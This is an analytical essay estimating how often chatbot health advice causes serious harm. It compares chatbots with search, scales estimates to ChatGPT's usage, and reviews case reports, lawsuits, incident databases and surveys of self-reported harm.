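Many people who ask a chatbot about their health would otherwise have used a search engine. Suppose that searching leads to a dangerously false answer 4% of the time, and that people believe and act on such answers as often as they do with a chatbot. The 4% is invented, since no audit has measured a comparable rate for search. A million searches would then cause 18 serious harms, so the net harm from chatbots in the middle case would fall from 22.5 to 4.5 per million questions. If the rate for search were 6%, the net figure would be −4.5, meaning that chatbots would prevent four or five serious harms per million questions.

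Each percentage point of difference in error rates changes the result by 4.5 harms, but existing audits are too small to detect a one-point difference. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 4% one, researchers would need to grade about 6,700 answers from each source, whereas Draelos and colleagues used 222 questions.

The little evidence available does not clearly favour search over chatbots. Search did worse in NPR's propaganda test, but in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using their usual sources did at least as well as chatbot users.

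People may also believe one source more often than the other. If they believe 30% of a chatbot's false answers and 20% of those from search, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would do as much harm as a search engine that is wrong 7.5% of the time. A chatbot's fluent, direct reply might well be more convincing than a page of links, but Enock and Margetts found that people trusted online search more than chatbots on most topics.

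Some users would otherwise have asked a professional. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that 15% of 2,093 UK adults surveyed in March 2026 had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. For someone who would have seen a doctor promptly, the net harm is probably close to the full 22.5 per million, assuming doctors make dangerous mistakes much less often.

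A quarter of people who had used AI for health advice gave long NHS waits as one of their main reasons. For someone who would otherwise have waited weeks without any advice, there are no errors from another source to subtract. But the formula also leaves out correct answers, which may matter a great deal to that person. In the Gallup survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier.

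### When the same people run every risk

Multiplying averages gives the right total only if people who believe false answers are no more likely than others to act on them or to be badly hurt. The invented example below uses the same averages as the middle case, but a tenth of users are more trusting, more likely to act on false answers and in worse health than the rest.

| | One user in ten | Everyone else | Average |
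|---|---|---|---|
| Newly believes a false answer | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Acts on it | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Comes to serious harm | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Serious harms in one million questions | 90 | 6 | |

If 5% of answers are dangerously false for both groups, the total is about 96 serious harms, more than four times the 22.5 calculated from the averages. Nearly all of them happen to the vulnerable tenth.

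Some evidence suggests that the risks cluster. In the Gallup survey, 32% of adults in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. People who can't afford a doctor are less likely to have anyone correct a chatbot's mistake, and poorer people tend to be in worse health.

The total can also be lower if the people most vulnerable to harm are less likely to believe false answers or act on them. In the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people with the most severe problems reported following a chatbot's advice less often than others did. If the vulnerable tenth in the example believed only 10% of false answers and acted on only 10% of those they believed, while the averages across all users stayed the same, the total would fall to about 11.

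The formula would still be exact if researchers measured each rate among the people left from the previous step. Severity, for instance, would be measured among people who had believed a false answer and acted on it. But no study has followed the same people from question to outcome, so the inputs come from different groups, such as undergraduates answering physics questions and patients in a waiting room.

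### From a million questions to everyone who asks

ChatGPT alone receives tens of millions of health questions a day. In January 2026, more than 40 million people a day asked it about health, by OpenAI's count, and health questions made up over 5% of all messages, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* adds that 200 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask at least one health question a week. By March, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal's editorial, put that weekly number above 230 million. The daily and weekly figures from January are consistent if people who ask about health do so on an average of 1.4 days a week.

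At one question per person per day, ChatGPT would receive about 14.6 billion health questions a year. Multiplying by the rates above gives these totals:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms a year, before subtracting other sources | 4,400 | 330,000 | 5.7 million |

If searches are wrong 4% of the time, subtracting the harm they would have caused reduces the middle estimate to about 66,000 serious harms a year. If they are wrong 6% of the time, ChatGPT instead prevents about 66,000 a year. The world total is therefore at least as uncertain as the rate per million, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT causes or prevents harm overall.

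These totals are probably too high, because the unsafe-answer rate comes from a set of questions skewed towards risky ones, and many everyday questions carry little risk. The most common subject in the Gallup survey was nutrition or exercise, which 59% of recent users had asked about. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, but only 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. If one health question in ten asked for advice that could hurt someone, the middle total would be 33,000.

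Questions about health insurance hardly affect the result. OpenAI counts 1.6 to 1.9 million of them a week, which is less than 1% of the total assumed here. Some omissions make the estimate too low, since many people ask more than one question a day and the figures cover only one company's chatbot.

### Recorded cases

The fact that only a handful of cases have been published is weak evidence against an estimate that chatbots seriously harm hundreds of thousands of people a year, because the cases that become public are mostly unusual ones. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known medical example, a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Blood tests and advice from poison specialists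 led the doctors to bromide. His level was 1,700 mg per litre, and the normal maximum is 7.3. He told them about ChatGPT only after his condition improved.

Bromide poisoning is so rare that doctors looked for an explanation. Fainting is less distinctive, so if a patient faints after taking Paxlovid with verapamil, a doctor could treat her without learning that she had consulted a chatbot.

Even in the bromide case, it is hard to say how much ChatGPT contributed. The man had studied nutrition, already followed a very restrictive diet and had decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. He had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors think this was probably meant for purposes such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. The harm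 may have followed from a true statement given without such a warning.

That mistake may also have become less likely. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake.

#### Lawsuits and court filings

Lawsuits provide more detail about what a chatbot said, but only from one side. For example, the parents who blame ChatGPT for their daughter's death from epilepsy say that she reduced her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 mg a day to nothing. No court has yet tested whether this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Estimating any harm the chatbot caused also depends on what she would have done without its help. She might have kept taking the drug or, if she had already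 decided to stop, stopped in some other way, possibly more abruptly.

Lawsuits also cover only people who suspect a chatbot, have a record of the conversation and can find a lawyer. Some suits concern other kinds of harm, such as one listed by Tanatarova in which Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of deceiving parents about risks to children.

Invented citations in court filings are much easier to detect. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers could not find the decisions, and in 2023 the judge fined the lawyers who had cited them $5,000. Court filings are often public, and the other side has a reason to check them. Nobody has a similar reason to check the advice a patient reads at home, so a count of fabricated citations is little help in estimating the number of medical injuries.

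#### Databases and missing denominators

Incident databases collect such cases, but their totals are not counts of injured people. The AI Incident Database groups several reports about the bromide poisoning under one incident. The OECD's monitor includes both injuries and studies of errors, such as the Penn State research in its entry *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice* (2026).

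*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some of them secondhand. The reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences without reporting them, or how many used the same chatbots safely.

The percentage of physicians who have seen a problem doesn't show how common it is among patients unless we also know how many patients each physician treated. CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026) describes a Canadian survey of 645 physicians, 97% of whom had intervened after a patient followed false or misleading online health information, including information from AI. If each physician had treated 5,000 patients, 97% would have seen at least one such case even if only about one patient in 1,400 had followed false information.

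The number of known cases can't narrow the calculated range either. If 50 serious injuries from ChatGPT's health answers became public in a year (an invented figure), they would be about one in 90 of the harms in the low case, one in 6,600 in the middle case and one in 114,000 in the high case. Doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so none of these proportions is obviously impossible. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that the medical profession still knows "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own.

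### Surveys of self-reported harm

Surveys avoid some of these gaps by asking a sample of people directly. Uswitch, a British price-comparison firm, announced in 2026 that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million Britons. The polling company Opinium had asked 837 adults who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem", and 23% said yes. Uswitch scaled this up to 5.4 million adults.

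The scaling is correct, but the question covers much more than injury. Among those who said yes, 30% reported embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. The health scares correspond to about 1.3 million adults, but that estimate is based on only around 46 people in the sample, and a scare need not involve physical harm. Respondents also judged for themselves whether the advice had caused the problem.

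King's College London had no product to promote in its survey, which was specifically about health. Of 866 people who had used AI for health advice, 59% thought this had been good for their physical health and about 10% thought it had been bad, including 1% who said "very bad". Eighteen percent said it had been bad for their mental health. Twenty-one percent had decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot said, though some of them will have had complaints too minor to need a doctor.

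Results from other surveys range from 10% to 81%, depending mainly on the question. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had encountered inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) presents a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents. Two-thirds of them had encountered some AI-related harm at least a few times, according to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*. That survey counted encountering false information, fraud or a deepfake as a harm, even if the person lost nothing. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites an American survey in which 10% said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them.

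| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *When Should I Trust This?* | Inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days | 81% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Encountering an AI-related harm, including false information | About 67% |
| Uswitch | Wrong advice that caused "a real problem" | 23% of people who asked for advice |
| Raynes and Maese | Health advice in the past 30 days that they believed was unsafe | 11% of recent health users |
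| King's College London | AI advice had been bad for their physical health | 10% of health users |
| American survey in *Ask ChatGPT* | Harm from following ChatGPT's guidance | 10% |

The share of people who encountered errors is several times the share who reported harm from them, as expected if most errors are trivial or people reject them. The 11% in the Gallup survey is especially hard to interpret because people who recognised advice as unsafe probably did not follow it, while those in the most danger may have thought it was sound.

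Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reports a Canadian Medical Association survey in which people who followed AI advice were five times more likely to experience harms than people who did not. Global News describes these harms as an adverse reaction or negative effect on health. The ratio is only a correlation and doesn't show that the advice caused the harms, since people who follow AI advice may be sicker or more willing to try treatments from any source. In a CTV interview published by CP24, the association's president spoke of a fivefold risk of reporting "self-harm", which appears to be the same finding in more alarming words.

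Online advice also harmed people before chatbots existed. The Laker, a local news site, reports another poll for the association in which 23% of Canadians had had an adverse reaction or negative effect after following health advice found anywhere online. Some of the people who now report harm from a chatbot might otherwise have reported harm from a website.

### Comparing the two ends

Although the surveys cover milder harms, the one by King's College London provides a rough check on the calculation. If the 866 respondents who used AI for health each asked one question a day on 1.4 days a week, each would ask about 73 questions a year. In the low case, none of them would come to serious harm in a year. In the middle case one or two would, and in the high case about 25. Only about nine said that, over the whole time they had used it, AI had been "very bad" for their physical health.

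This is weak evidence against the high case. Some respondents may rarely ask about health, and people who have died or are too ill to answer are missing from the survey. Other respondents may have been harmed without realising that a chatbot's answer caused the harm, or may have judged that its good advice outweighed one serious mistake. The survey can't distinguish the low case from the middle one, because a sample of 866 could easily include no serious harm under either.
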